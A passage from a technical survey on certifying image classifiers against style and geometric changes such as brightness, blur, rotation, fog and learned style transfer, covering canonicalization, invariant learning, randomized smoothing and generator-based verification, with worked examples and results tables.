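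Another weakness matters if an attacker can alter pixels as well as style. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) points out that the choice of version may be discontinuous. When two versions have almost equal scores, a tiny pixel change can change which one is chosen and give the classifier a very different picture. A proof of invariance to hue shifts therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to small pixel changes, either alone or combined with hue shifts.

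### What invariance costs in accuracy

Lindner and colleagues measured this drawback for geometric changes, which raise the same problem as style changes. They rotated, sheared and resized handwritten characters from the EMNIST collection, and rotated three-dimensional shapes stored as sets of points. An equivariant network's internal features change predictably with the input, so pooling over them can make the final answer invariant.

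| Method | Characters, original | Characters, altered | 3D shapes, original | 3D shapes, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on altered copies | 83.2% | 82.1% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| Equivariant network | 84.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| Canonicalization with a trained score | 76.7% | 75.6% | 70.1% | 68.2% |
| Canonicalization without retraining | 64.4% | 56.1% | 60.6% | 59.6% |

An exactly invariant method would be equally accurate on original and altered inputs. The equivariant network achieves this on the shapes, where a rotation only moves each point. On the characters, where rotation also requires recalculating every pixel on a grid, its accuracy drops slightly. The gap is much larger for canonicalization without retraining, so its search evidently doesn't find the same version of an input every time. It is still the most accurate method on altered inputs among those that leave the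 classifier unchanged, but it is much less accurate than the plain classifier on unaltered inputs.

Lindner and colleagues recover most of this lost accuracy with a gate, which transforms an image only if it looks different enough from the training data. However, the gate breaks the invariance argument, because the classifier can receive two different pictures if one version of an image passes through unchanged while another goes through the search.

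Equivariant networks can also handle colour. They apply each filter in several hue-shifted copies, so a hue shift of the input only permutes the copies' outputs, and taking the maximum or average of those outputs removes the shift's effect. The guarantee covers only the shifts built into the network, so a network with three copies, 120° apart, has none for a shift of 60°. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) reports better robustness to hue shifts on every dataset tested, but a ResNet-18 with such filters throughout needs 10.3 billion multiplications per image instead of 3.6 billion. Colour equivariance need not reduce accuracy on unshifted images. In *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024), a hue-equivariant network matched a conventional one on CIFAR-10, and colour-equivariant networks beat the baselines at distinguishing car models and pet breeds.

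### Learning what to ignore

Nobody can write down c for rain or oil painting, so researchers try to learn it from examples. Much of the theory starts from a causal model in which content and style together produce the image, but only content determines the label. Content may influence style (an Arctic hare tends to have the colour of its surroundings), but changing the hare's colour does not change what animal it is. If a classifier could find the content in the pixels and rely only on that, it would therefore withstand any change of style.

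von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove that this is possible under certain assumptions. The training data consist of pairs of images with the same content but partly different styles. A network g turns each image into a list of numbers, and training minimizes

(average squared distance between g(x) and g(x̃)) − (entropy of g(x)),

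where x and x̃ are the two images of a pair. The first term pushes g to ignore whatever differs within a pair. The entropy term rewards outputs that spread out, so g can't simply return the same numbers for every image. At the exact minimum, g(x) contains all the information about content and nothing else about the image. If g still depended on style anywhere, some pairs would get different outputs there, and if it dropped part of the content, its entropy would be lower than it could be.

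The theorem depends on four main assumptions:

- The image determines both content and style, so two different combinations never produce the same picture. A whiteout violates this.
- Essentially every combination of content and style can occur in the data.
- Every aspect of style has some chance of changing within a pair, and the changes cover at least a small range around each starting value.
- Training has unlimited data, finds the true minimum and uses as many output numbers as there are dimensions of content.

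In simulations that satisfied most of these conditions, the learned numbers explained between 98% and 100% of the variation in content. Rendered pictures of seven kinds of object were harder. When von Kügelgen and colleagues changed the hue settings in the rendering program, the object's class could be predicted from g(x) with a perfect score of 1.00. When they distorted the colours of the finished pictures, as practitioners do, the score fell to 0.42. Small random crops alone gave 0.14, because the network encoded the background colour instead. Crops and colour distortion together brought the score back to 1.00.

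This experiment shows a limit that better optimization can't remove. The theorem defines content as whatever stays the same within every pair, so whoever designs the pairs decides what counts as content. If the pairs vary the hue of bananas, the network learns to ignore ripeness, even if the proof holds. Von Kügelgen and colleagues urge particular care in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging.

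More recent theorems still rely on assumptions, but different ones. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) uses images from several domains instead of matched pairs. It recovers content up to an invertible relabelling, but recovering style as well requires a further assumption about how content and style affect the image. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) finds the factors shared by several kinds of data, assuming that shared factors can influence the specific ones but not the reverse. *SplitJEPA* (2026) separates what stays constant from what varies without reconstructing images, but its theorem again concerns the exact minimum under a stated model of the data.

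None of these results certifies a particular trained network, because real training stops short of the minimum and the theorems don't limit how much the output then depends on style. It is also debatable whether style should be removed at all. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) proposes separating the features that vary between environments from those that don't, and using both. Style can help if it still correlates with the label when the classifier is used. A classifier that has to withstand an adversary's choice of style can't rely on that correlation, so using content alone seems safer for a certificate.

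### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses labelled data from several environments, such as photographs from different countries, and needs no matched pairs. It aims to learn features Φ and a single final classifier w that has the lowest possible error on those features in every environment. Suppose boats appear on water in 95% of one country's boat pictures but in only 70% of another's. The best weight for "water" then differs between the two countries, which should rule out water as a feature, while the shape of the hull is equally informative in both.

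Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that this reasoning often fails. Their model has two labels. For each label, the content features have the same normal distribution in every environment, while the average of the style features depends on both the label and the environment. If the image is a linear function of these features, the method succeeds when there are more environments than dimensions of style. With fewer environments, its best solution relies on style.

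To see why, suppose style consists of two numbers, blueness and haze, with equal spread everywhere. Bird pictures average 3 for blueness and 1 for haze in country A, and 1 and 3 in country B. Bicycle pictures average the same numbers with a minus sign. Neither number alone has a stable link to the label, but their sum averages 4 for birds and −4 for bicycles in both countries, so it looks as invariant as content. In a country where bird pictures average −3 and −1, the sum predicts the wrong label. Training data from a third country where they average 1 and 1 would have exposed the problem, because no weighted combination of blueness and haze is equally informative in all three. Photographs probably have far more dimensions of style than any dataset has environments.

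When the image is a non-linear function of the features, as it presumably is for photographs, the number of training environments is no longer a useful guide to whether a classifier will ignore style. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only content when the style features lie near those of a training environment, and uses style everywhere else. With 100 dimensions of style and one choice of their settings, it can differ from the ideal predictor on only about four training images in a million, so the training objective hardly penalizes it. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinary classifier on almost every image. If the link between style and label is also reversed strongly enough there, its error rate can exceed 97%. This proves that such predictors exist and look nearly optimal in training, but not that training will usually find one.

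### The missing link to unseen styles

The same construction works against any method that evaluates a classifier only on training styles. A classifier that is perfect on those styles can be altered to misclassify every image in another style, such as woodcuts, without changing its other answers. No amount of data from the training styles can distinguish the two classifiers, so a guarantee for woodcuts needs an assumption that links them to the training styles.

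Normalization relates an unseen brightness to a seen one through the formula ax + b. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues relies instead on the assumption that training covers essentially every combination of content and style. Small changes within each pair are then enough, because they link each style to its neighbours across the whole range. Rosenfeld and colleagues observe that if the training environments cover the range of styles, ordinary training could be expected to work as well as invariant risk minimization.

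A classifier may struggle with a familiar type of change at a strength not covered in training. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, warns that training on rotations of up to 10° may not make a classifier robust to larger ones. A larger rotation is still the same kind of change, whereas a woodcut may resemble the training images only in what it depicts.

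## Certificates for style changes controlled by a few known parameters

Blurring a photograph destroys detail, so canonicalization, which needs reversible changes, can't give an exact guarantee against it. But a blur is controlled by one number, its width, and changes in brightness, contrast and rotation also have only a few parameters. A certificate for such changes can cover a range of parameter values instead of a ball around the image, so the size of the change in pixel distance no longer matters.

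The toy network with pixels x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3 shows the advantage of knowing that one parameter controls both pixels. The network returns label A if h₁ − h₂ is positive, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When each pixel could vary by 0.2 on its own, interval arithmetic gave a lower limit of −0.2 for h₁ − h₂, so the proof failed. If a single brightness offset b between −0.2 and 0.2 shifts both pixels instead, their sum becomes 0.8 + 2b, while their difference stays at 0.2 because the offset cancels. So h₁ − h₂ = 0.6 + 2b, which is at least 0.2, and the label is A over the whole range.

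### Adding noise to the setting

*TSS* (Transformation-Specific Smoothing; Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to randomized smoothing. Ordinary smoothing adds separate noise to every colour value. For brightness, *TSS* instead draws one random offset for each copy of the image and adds it to all the pixels. The smoothed classifier g again returns the label that the network f gives most often.

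This yields a certificate if the change is resolvable, which means that applying it twice is the same as applying it once with a combined setting. If T_α(x) is the image x after a change with setting α, then for any two settings α and β there must be a setting γ with

T_β(T_α(x)) = T_γ(x) for every image x.

For a fixed α, γ must also vary smoothly with β, and different values of β must give different values of γ. Brightness is the simplest case, because adding α and then β is the same as adding α + β. Li and colleagues call such changes additive.

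Suppose someone lightens x by b before it reaches g. Because g adds a random offset e to each copy, the input to f is x + b + e, the original image with a total offset of b + e. For every photograph and every network, the lightening therefore only moves the centre of the bell curve of total offsets from 0 to b.

If σ = 0.3 and f returns label A on 99% of the copies of the unaltered image, how far can the curve move before A loses its majority? The worst possible network answers A for every total offset below 0.698 and something else above it, since 99% of the original curve lies to the left of 0.698. When the curve moves right by b, A's share falls to Φ((0.698 − b)/0.3), where Φ gives the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a point. The share reaches one half at b = 0.698. Li and colleagues prove that no network does worse, using the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of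 statistical tests. The certificate is

|b| < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

which for pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01 gives 0.15 × 4.653, or about 0.70.

The formula is the same as for pixel noise, but the radius is in units of brightness. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a brightness offset of 0.70 has an L2 size of about 270, whereas pixel noise with σ = 1 could not certify an L2 radius of even 4.

### What happens when pixel values are clipped

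The argument requires successive offsets to add exactly. Li and colleagues certify pure changes of brightness and contrast, in which pixel values may leave the range from 0 to 1, but cameras and image files usually clip values to that range. Suppose an attacker adds 0.4 to a pixel at 0.9, and the random offset is then −0.4. Without clipping, the pixel rises to 1.3 and returns to 0.9. With clipping, it stops at 1 and then drops to 0.6, while a darker pixel at 0.5 still returns to 0.5. No single offset could change the first pixel this way and leave the second unchanged.

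For ordinary image files, the certificate therefore holds exactly only if the attacker's offset pushes no pixel below 0 or above 1. An offset of 0.7 would push most pixels of a typical photograph above 1, so the usable range of offsets is smaller than the certified range.

Smoothing also uses more computation than necessary to handle unclipped brightness changes. Subtracting the image's mean cancels any offset exactly, and the network then runs only once. Smoothing is more useful for changes that no simple formula can cancel.

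### Blur, contrast and combinations

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, using weights from a bell curve. If α is the variance of that curve, blurring with α and then with β is the same as blurring once with α + β. Gaussian blur is therefore additive although nobody can reverse it. (The identity is exact for the ideal curve. A program that cuts the curve off or samples it at whole pixels satisfies it only approximately.)

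A blur can't be negative, so Li and colleagues draw the random blur from an exponential distribution instead of a normal one. This distribution is memoryless, which means that among the draws that exceed α, the excess over α has the same distribution as a fresh draw. If someone has already blurred the image by α, the total blur therefore has the same distribution as the original draws that exceed α.

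For example, suppose the random blur averages 10 and f mislabels at most 1% of the copies of the unaltered image. A fraction e^(−α/10) of the draws exceed α. Even if all the errors fall among these draws, they make up at most 0.01/e^(−α/10) of them. Label A keeps its majority if this share is below one half, so the certificate covers every α below 10 × ln 50, or about 39. Normal noise with the same standard deviation would require negative blurs, and the earlier formula would give a limit of only 23.

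On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified blurs up to α = 36, for which the bell curve has a standard deviation of 6 pixels. With an average random blur of 5, f had to be right on about 99.96% of the copies to certify α = 36, and no test image qualified. With an average of 10, about 98.6% was enough, and certified accuracy was 51.6%. Using this much blur lowered clean accuracy from 63.4% to 59.2%, because g classifies blurred copies even when the image it receives is sharp.

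The blur certificate shows only that blurring a given image further will not change the classifier's answer. If the image is already blurred, the certificate does not cover the sharp original, because the original is not a blurred version of that image. A certificate for unclipped brightness changes does cover the original, even when computed for an altered image.

Changing brightness and contrast together is resolvable but not additive. Let the change add b to every pixel and then multiply by e^k. Applying it with the settings (k, b) and then with (k′, b′) gives

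e^(k′)(e^k(x + b) + b′) = e^(k + k′)(x + b + e^(−k)b′).

The contrast settings add up, but the second brightness offset shrinks or grows with the first contrast setting. If the attacker doubles the contrast, a random offset of 0.2 acts like an offset of only 0.1 on the original scale. Li and colleagues allow for this by calculating how far the rescaled noise could lower A's share of the votes, then applying the normal formula to the reduced share.

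Additive changes with independent normal noise share a single budget. If σᵢ is the noise on setting αᵢ, the certificate holds as long as

√(Σ(αᵢ/σᵢ)²) < ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, one setting alone may change by up to 2.33 times its noise level. If four settings change together, each may change by only half as much. Adding settings of this type reduces the certified range but doesn't increase the number of copies the formula requires.

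### Rotation, where the parts do not quite add up

Rotation changes position, not style, but it shows how to handle changes that are only nearly resolvable. Turning an image by 15° twice produces a slightly different picture from turning it by 30° once, because after each turn the program calculates new pixel values on the grid, usually as weighted averages of four neighbours, which blurs the picture a little. The difference between the two pictures is called the interpolation error. Resizing an image causes the same problem.

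Fischer and colleagues handle the interpolation error with two layers of smoothing. The outer layer adds noise to the angle, and the inner layer adds noise to the pixels. If the interpolation error is at most E and the inner classifier is certified for pixel changes up to size E, the inner classifier gives the same answer for the picture turned twice and the picture turned once. The argument for resolvable changes then applies again.

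The remaining task is to find E, and Fischer and colleagues offer three versions with different guarantees:

- The simplest version ignores the interpolation error, so its guarantee is only heuristic.
- The distributional version estimates E from training images. The certificate is then valid for a randomly drawn image with a stated probability, provided the image comes from the same distribution.
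- The individual version calculates E for the image at hand. Since that image may already have been turned, the program works out limits for every pixel of every original that could have produced it.

Using the distributional version, Fischer and colleagues report a provable accuracy of 73% for rotations of up to 30° in either direction on Restricted ImageNet, an easier version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. On the full ImageNet, Li and colleagues list the method's provable accuracy as 16%, and only against an attacker who picks the angle at random.

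Li and colleagues take a different route that covers the worst angle:

1. Choose evenly spaced angles across the range and turn the image by each.
2. Certify each of these pictures against small pixel changes with ordinary smoothing, and let R be the smallest certified radius.
3. Prove that the picture at every angle in between lies within a distance R of one of the chosen pictures.

The third step compares pictures on a much finer grid of angles. A Lipschitz bound, calculated from the image's own colour differences, limits how much the distance can change between grid points. One CIFAR-10 setting used 556 main angles with 200 finer ones in each gap, or about 111,000 angles in total. Comparing the pictures took under two seconds on average, and only the pictures at the 556 main angles had to go through the computationally heavy smoothed classifier.

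The same procedure could handle clipping because, as Li and colleagues point out, it works whenever pixel values change continuously with the setting. On a 224 × 224 colour image, two offsets that differ by d produce images at most 388d apart, because clipping can only bring values closer together. If the certified pixel radius were 0.5 at every chosen offset, about 320 evenly spaced offsets would cover all clipped brightness changes up to 0.4. However, the classifier must then recognise images under pixel noise, which lowers its accuracy far more than noise on the brightness setting does.

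### Results on ImageNet

Li and colleagues tested each method on 500 ImageNet pictures. An ordinary classifier with the same architecture got 74.4% of the unaltered pictures right. The fourth column below shows how many it still got right when an attack searched for the worst setting.

| Change | Clean accuracy, smoothed | Certified accuracy | Ordinary classifier under attack | Time per certificate |
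|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±0.4 | 72.2% | 70.0% | 18.4% | 45 s |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 72.2% | 61.4% | 0.0% | 326 s |
| Gaussian blur, α up to 36 | 59.2% | 51.6% | 8.2% | 46 s |
| Blur, shift, brightness and contrast (smaller ranges) | 61.6% | 32.8% | 4.0% | 238 s |
| Rotation, ±30° | 46.2% | 30.4% | 37.0% | 2,358 s |
| Change of size, ±30% | 50.8% | 26.4% | 49.8% | 1,201 s |

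For brightness, the certificate reduces accuracy very little, and the smoothed classifier is far more robust than the ordinary one. The 70.0% figure is also remarkable compared with the certified accuracies for small pixel changes, although it does not account for clipping.

The results for rotation are much weaker. Certified accuracy was 30.4%, and under attack the smoothed classifier got 37.8% right, barely more than the ordinary classifier's 37.0%. For changes of size, the smoothed classifier did clearly worse than the ordinary one, with 36.4% against 49.8%. The ordinary classifier is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants good performance on resized pictures, since the smoothed one offers a proof but is less accurate. Pixel noise causes most of the loss. Halving the noise raised clean accuracy in the rotation test to 55.6% but lowered certified accuracy to 9.8%.

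The rotation certificate also assumes that the program blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image. This keeps the corners from changing abruptly as the image turns, but it could remove an object near a corner. Computing the certificate takes about 39 minutes per image on a machine with one graphics card, or nearly two weeks for the 500 test images.

### Changes without a formula

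Defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation don't combine neatly, and they are hard to bound mathematically. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, therefore train a surrogate, a network that imitates the change. It takes an image x and a setting θ and returns

H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

F₁ turns the setting into a list of numbers, F₂ does the same for the image, and H turns the sum of the two lists back into a picture. Because the setting is added, as a brightness offset is, much of the argument for additive changes still applies. To deal with the part that doesn't, Hao and colleagues add a second source of noise inside the surrogate, just before H.

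The certified radius is

R = (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / (2M), where M is the largest value of √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²).

σ₁ is the noise on the setting and σ₂ the noise inside the surrogate. D measures how far the surrogate departs from an additive change at a given setting. If D is always 0, M equals 1/σ₁ and the formula is the same as the one for brightness. With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.1, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, this gives a radius of 1.16. If D can reach 0.2, M rises from 2 to 2.83 and the radius falls to 0.82. More noise inside the surrogate would reduce the loss, but would also make the pictures harder to classify.

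The certificate has to hold for the real style change, not only for the surrogate that imitates it. Hao and colleagues prove that if the surrogate's output is always within a distance ε of the real result, a certified radius of R for the surrogate guarantees a radius of at least R(1 − Aε) for the real change. A depends on the surrogate's derivatives, not on the classifier. If Aε is 0.1, the guaranteed radius shrinks by a tenth, and if Aε reaches 1, no radius is guaranteed.

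Hao and colleagues argue that the loss is negligible in practice, and their published accuracies include the correction. But the theorem takes ε as given, and ε must bound the surrogate's error for every image and setting covered. Measuring that error on sample pictures can't establish this, because the error may be larger on others. Hao and colleagues also find M by a numerical search, which can miss the true maximum and make the radius too large. The certificate is valid only if ε and M are both upper limits, so it is weaker than the one for brightness, where the formula is known.

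On CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy was 45.3% for pixelation, 44.6% for zoom blur and 25.0% for defocus blur. When an attack searched for the worst defocus setting, the smoothed classifier still got 25.5% right, compared with 16.6% for an undefended network, so a better proof could have certified little more. On CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, certified accuracy for defocus blur was 13.1%. All the test pictures were tiny, so these results don't show whether a surrogate would be accurate enough on full-sized photographs.

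### Deterministic certificates

Larger programs can certify real networks without random copies, as the toy calculation did with a single offset b. DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, calculates linear limits on each pixel's value as a function of the setting. For a rotation, these limits show roughly how light or dark a pixel can become as the angle goes from, say, 4° to 5°. Bound propagation then carries the limits through the network. Another tool, Semantify-NN, writes the change as extra layers at the front of the network, so that the setting becomes the input and a standard verifier can check the combined network.

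In tests by Li and colleagues, DeepG certified 62.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures for rotations of up to 10°, compared with 70.6% for their own method. At 30°, DeepG certified only 10.6%, compared with 63.6%. Plain interval arithmetic certified 20.2% at 10° and none at 30°. Each program had up to 1,000 seconds per image, and none could handle ImageNet. Fischer and colleagues likewise say that such methods don't yet scale to networks as large as ResNet-50. The limits come out too wide, as in the toy example, and splitting the range to tighten them takes time.

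The comparison is not entirely fair to the deterministic tools. Their proofs have no error probability, and Semantify-NN includes clipping in its definition of brightness and contrast. Semantify-NN certified at most 74% of handwritten digits, while Li and colleagues reported 97.6% for a wider range of contrast without clipping. The harder task may explain some of that gap.

If a change has only finitely many settings, none of these methods is necessary. A phone app with 40 fixed colour filters can produce only 40 versions of a photograph, so running the classifier on all of them shows whether it withstands the filters on that photograph. This check is sound and complete, even for a very large network. VeriVis, a tool by Pei and colleagues, uses this approach for shifts by whole pixels. The approach fails if the user can adjust a filter's strength continuously with a slider.

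### When the list of settings grows

Combining changes that are not resolvable multiplies the number of pictures to certify. If rotation takes 556 angles and resizing takes as many steps, the two together take over 300,000 pictures. On ImageNet, where rotation alone takes 39 minutes per image, adding a second parameter with 100 steps would raise this to about 65 hours. A homography, which relates two photographs of a flat surface such as a road sign taken from different viewpoints, has eight parameters, so ten steps for each would give 100 million combinations. For deterministic methods that split the range, the number of pieces grows in the same way.

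Li and colleagues say that their framework could in theory cover all six of the changes they study at once, but they mainly test single changes and pairs. This is partly because of the computation required and partly because, they say, pictures altered in more than two ways can become hard even for people to recognise. A certificate covering such combinations would then include pictures that no longer have a correct label.

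All of these certificates cover "arbitrary" changes only in the narrowest sense, where the attacker may pick any setting within a named family of changes. Weather is hard to cover even in this sense, because Li and colleagues require the settings to determine the altered image completely. A number for the severity of snow doesn't specify where the flakes are, and specifying the positions of 1,000 flakes would add 2,000 settings. Hao and colleagues use snow to illustrate certified severity, but their certified results don't include any weather.

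In the textbook model of even fog, a pixel x that shows something at distance d becomes tx + (1 − t)a, where a is the colour of the fog and t = e^(−βd) falls as the density β rises. Fog of density β₁ followed by fog of density β₂ gives the same picture as fog of density β₁ + β₂, so the change is additive and the exponential argument for blur would apply. However, the program would need the distance at every pixel, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record. Real fog is also patchy and glows around headlights, and each of these effects adds parameters.

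Training for certified changes can still help with weather that the certificate doesn't cover. Li and colleagues trained classifiers for blur, shift, brightness and contrast, then tested them on standard collections of corrupted pictures, which include fog, snow and frost, at the highest severity. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary network and 65.6% for AugMix, a method that trains on mixtures of altered images. On ImageNet, it was 21.9%, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary network and 25.7% for AugMix. These are averages over particular corrupted images, so they don't guarantee that a classifier will withstand the worst snowfall.

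Artistic style is even harder to describe with a few parameters. Describing it by feature statistics takes two numbers per feature map, so a layer with 512 maps needs 1,024 parameters, and a different network would have different maps. Researchers haven't agreed on a shorter list that distinguishes a woodcut from a watercolour. A generative model can learn such a list from examples, but a certificate based on it covers only the images that the model can generate.

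## Certificates for style changes learned from images

GSmooth's surrogate network imitates changes that a program can already make. A conditional generative model can instead learn a change from examples alone, such as photographs of the same street on clear and snowy days. The model takes an image x and a code z, which is a short list of numbers, and returns an altered image G(x, z), in which the snow depends on the code. A limited range of codes defines a perturbation set, and a verifier can try to prove that no code in the range changes the classifier's answer.

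### A perturbation set defined by a generator

In 2020, Wong and Kolter proposed perturbation sets of this kind in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*. Their model, a conditional variational autoencoder, consists of three networks that train together on pairs of images, an original x and an altered version x̃:

- The encoder receives both images and describes the change between them as a code.
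- The generator receives x and the code and tries to reproduce x̃.
- The prior network receives only x and predicts which codes are likely. For each number in the code it gives a mean and a standard deviation, written together as μ(x) and σ(x).

Training rewards accurate reproductions and codes that agree with the prior network's predictions. The perturbation set then contains every image that the generator can make from x with a code near the mean:

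S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}.

Here z measures the distance from the mean in standard deviations, and δ limits the size of z. The centre of the set, at z = 0, is a picture with the average change, not the original photograph. If the training pairs contain fog of many densities, a small δ covers only pictures whose fog is close to average. Pictures with thinner or thicker fog, and even the clear original, may lie outside the set.

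Wong and Kolter prove two bounds on how well such a set covers real changes, as Wu, Tagomori and colleagues explain in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022). (This is a different group from the one that studied feature statistics.) For a real pair x and x̃, some z satisfies both

‖z‖ ≤ α and ‖G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) − x̃‖ ≤ β.

The first bound means that a set with δ of at least α contains the generator's best imitation of x̃. The second means that this imitation is within pixel distance β of the real picture.

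Both bounds require the model's average loss to be below certain thresholds, and α and β grow with that loss. The average is over the whole population of image pairs, so nobody can measure it exactly. The bounds also hold with high probability, not for every pair. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may fail in practice.

These two bounds also concern only coverage. They show that a real foggy picture probably has a close neighbour in the set, but the set may also contain unwanted pictures, such as ones with fog so thick that human judges would not label them.

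### Verifying the generator and classifier as one network

For a given photograph, μ(x) and σ(x) are fixed numbers. If the generator's output goes straight into the classifier f, the two form a single network whose only variable input is z. The verifier has to prove that

f(G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x))) = y whenever ‖z‖ ≤ δ.

This is another norm-bounded problem, but the distance is now between codes. Wu and colleagues use codes of eight numbers, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values.

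The generator's last layer complicates verification because it usually applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which turns any number v into a colour value between 0 and 1. Most verifiers were designed for functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, so they have to enclose the sigmoid's curve between straight lines. If v can lie anywhere from 0 to 4, for example, the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to 0.98, and the straight line between those end points is a valid lower limit. At v = 2, this line allows a colour value as low as 0.74, while the true value is 0.88. The verifier may therefore report a counterexample with a colour value of 0.75 at v = 2, which the generator can never produce.

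Wu and colleagues remove these false counterexamples as they appear:

1. Enclose every sigmoid between two straight lines, and ask a verifier whether any code in the range could change the label.
2. If none can, the proof is finished, because the enclosure includes everything the real network can do.
3. If the verifier reports a counterexample, compare it with the true sigmoids. If all the values match, the generated image really does fool the classifier.
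4. If some values don't match, tighten the limits on those sigmoids and return to step 1.

In the example, the tighter limit bends at the true point, rising from 0.5 to 0.88 at v = 2 and then to 0.98, which excludes the false value of 0.75. A CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072 sigmoids, most of which probably make little difference to the label. The program therefore adds at most 30 bends in the first round and doubles that maximum in each later round. This gradual refinement worked better than adding bends to every sigmoid from the start. On one pair of MNIST networks, it raised the average largest δ that the verifier could certify from 0.137 to 0.157.

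Refinement brought a modest gain. For one pair of CIFAR-10 networks and learned fog, it raised the average largest δ proved from 0.273 to 0.287, and the average time to prove it from 34 to 141 seconds. Newer verifiers don't need a separate method for sigmoids. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition, can apply branch and bound to general non-linear functions.

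### Results for learned fog, brightness, contrast and blur

Wu and colleagues trained a separate generator for each type of change. They then ran the verifier for up to 20 minutes on each of the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the classifier labelled correctly. The table shows how many images the verifier certified.

| Learned change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
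| Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Certified accuracy would be lower than these counts suggest, because they leave out every image that the classifier already gets wrong. An image without a certificate may still be robust, since the verifier may have run out of time. Comparing the rows can't show whether fog is more harmful than blur, because each generator has its own spread of codes, so δ = 0.5 may be a large change in one row and a small one in another.

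On the most generous reading, δ limits each of the eight numbers in the fog code separately. A code drawn at random from the prior network's predictions then has a 38% chance of meeting the limit of δ = 0.5 on any one number, but only about a 0.05% chance of meeting it on all eight. At δ = 0.1, the chance of meeting the limit on all eight is about two in a billion. The share of foggy pictures covered could be much larger, because some of the numbers may hardly affect the image. But even if only one number mattered, δ = 0.5 would cover 38% of the changes that the model predicts, and δ = 0.1 would cover 8%.

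The fog was also artificial, because the generator learned from training pairs made by a program that adds simulated fog to CIFAR-10 photographs. The same training would work on pairs of real photographs, but collecting them is laborious because somebody has to photograph the same scene in each kind of weather.

The classifier in these tests had two convolutional layers with three filters each, followed by layers of 25 and 10 neurons. That gives it a few thousand parameters, compared with about 25 million in a ResNet-50. Wu and colleagues say that existing verifiers are too limited in capacity to handle popular architectures such as ResNet.

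### Training on the change to be certified

A classifier is easier to certify against a change if its training included that change. Wu and colleagues compared four ways of training on MNIST digits, using a generator that had learned to shear the digits, or slant them like italic type. Shear changes a digit's shape rather than its style, but the same comparison would work for a learned style. The last two columns give the share of 500 correctly classified digits that the verifier certified.

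| Training method | Accuracy, original digits | Accuracy, generated digits | Certified, δ = 0.05 | Certified, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Against small pixel changes | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| On the expected shear | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

Training on the expected shear raised the certified share at δ = 0.1 from 62.4% to 86.6% and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. Networks trained with invariant risk minimization and networks trained against pixel changes had nearly the same accuracy on generated digits, but their certified shares at δ = 0.1 were 37.0% and 73.8%, respectively. A test on sampled images would not have shown this difference. Some of the difference may reflect how hard each network is to verify rather than how often it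 fails.

Wu and colleagues call the property in this comparison "targeted robustness", which normally means that the proof rules out one chosen wrong label, not all nine. The percentages may therefore overstate full robustness.

### One generator for each style

Yuan, Wang and Su claim the first certification under style transfer and weather filters in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023). Their framework, GCERT, learns a style from two unmatched collections of pictures, such as photographs from sunny days and photographs from rainy days. One generator turns sunny pictures into rainy ones, and a second does the reverse. Training requires that a picture passed through both comes back unchanged, so GCERT doesn't need photographs of the same scene in both kinds of weather. An extra input t, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the style.

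For a given photograph, the only thing that varies is t, so all degrees of rain lie on a line segment in the generator's input. The toy network from earlier, which returns label A if h₁ − h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is positive, shows why this makes exact verification easier. Suppose a toy generator changes the pixels 0.5 and 0.3 to

x₁ = 0.5 − 0.4t and x₂ = 0.3 + 0.2t.

The sum is 0.8 − 0.2t, which stays positive. The difference is 0.2 − 0.6t, which becomes negative after t = 1/3, so ReLU replaces it with zero from there. So h₁ − h₂ equals 0.6 + 0.4t up to t = 1/3 and 0.8 − 0.2t afterwards. A function made of straight pieces has its lowest value at the end of a piece, so checking t = 0, 1/3 and 1 is enough. The values there are 0.6, 0.73 and 0.6, all positive, which proves that the label is A at every extent.

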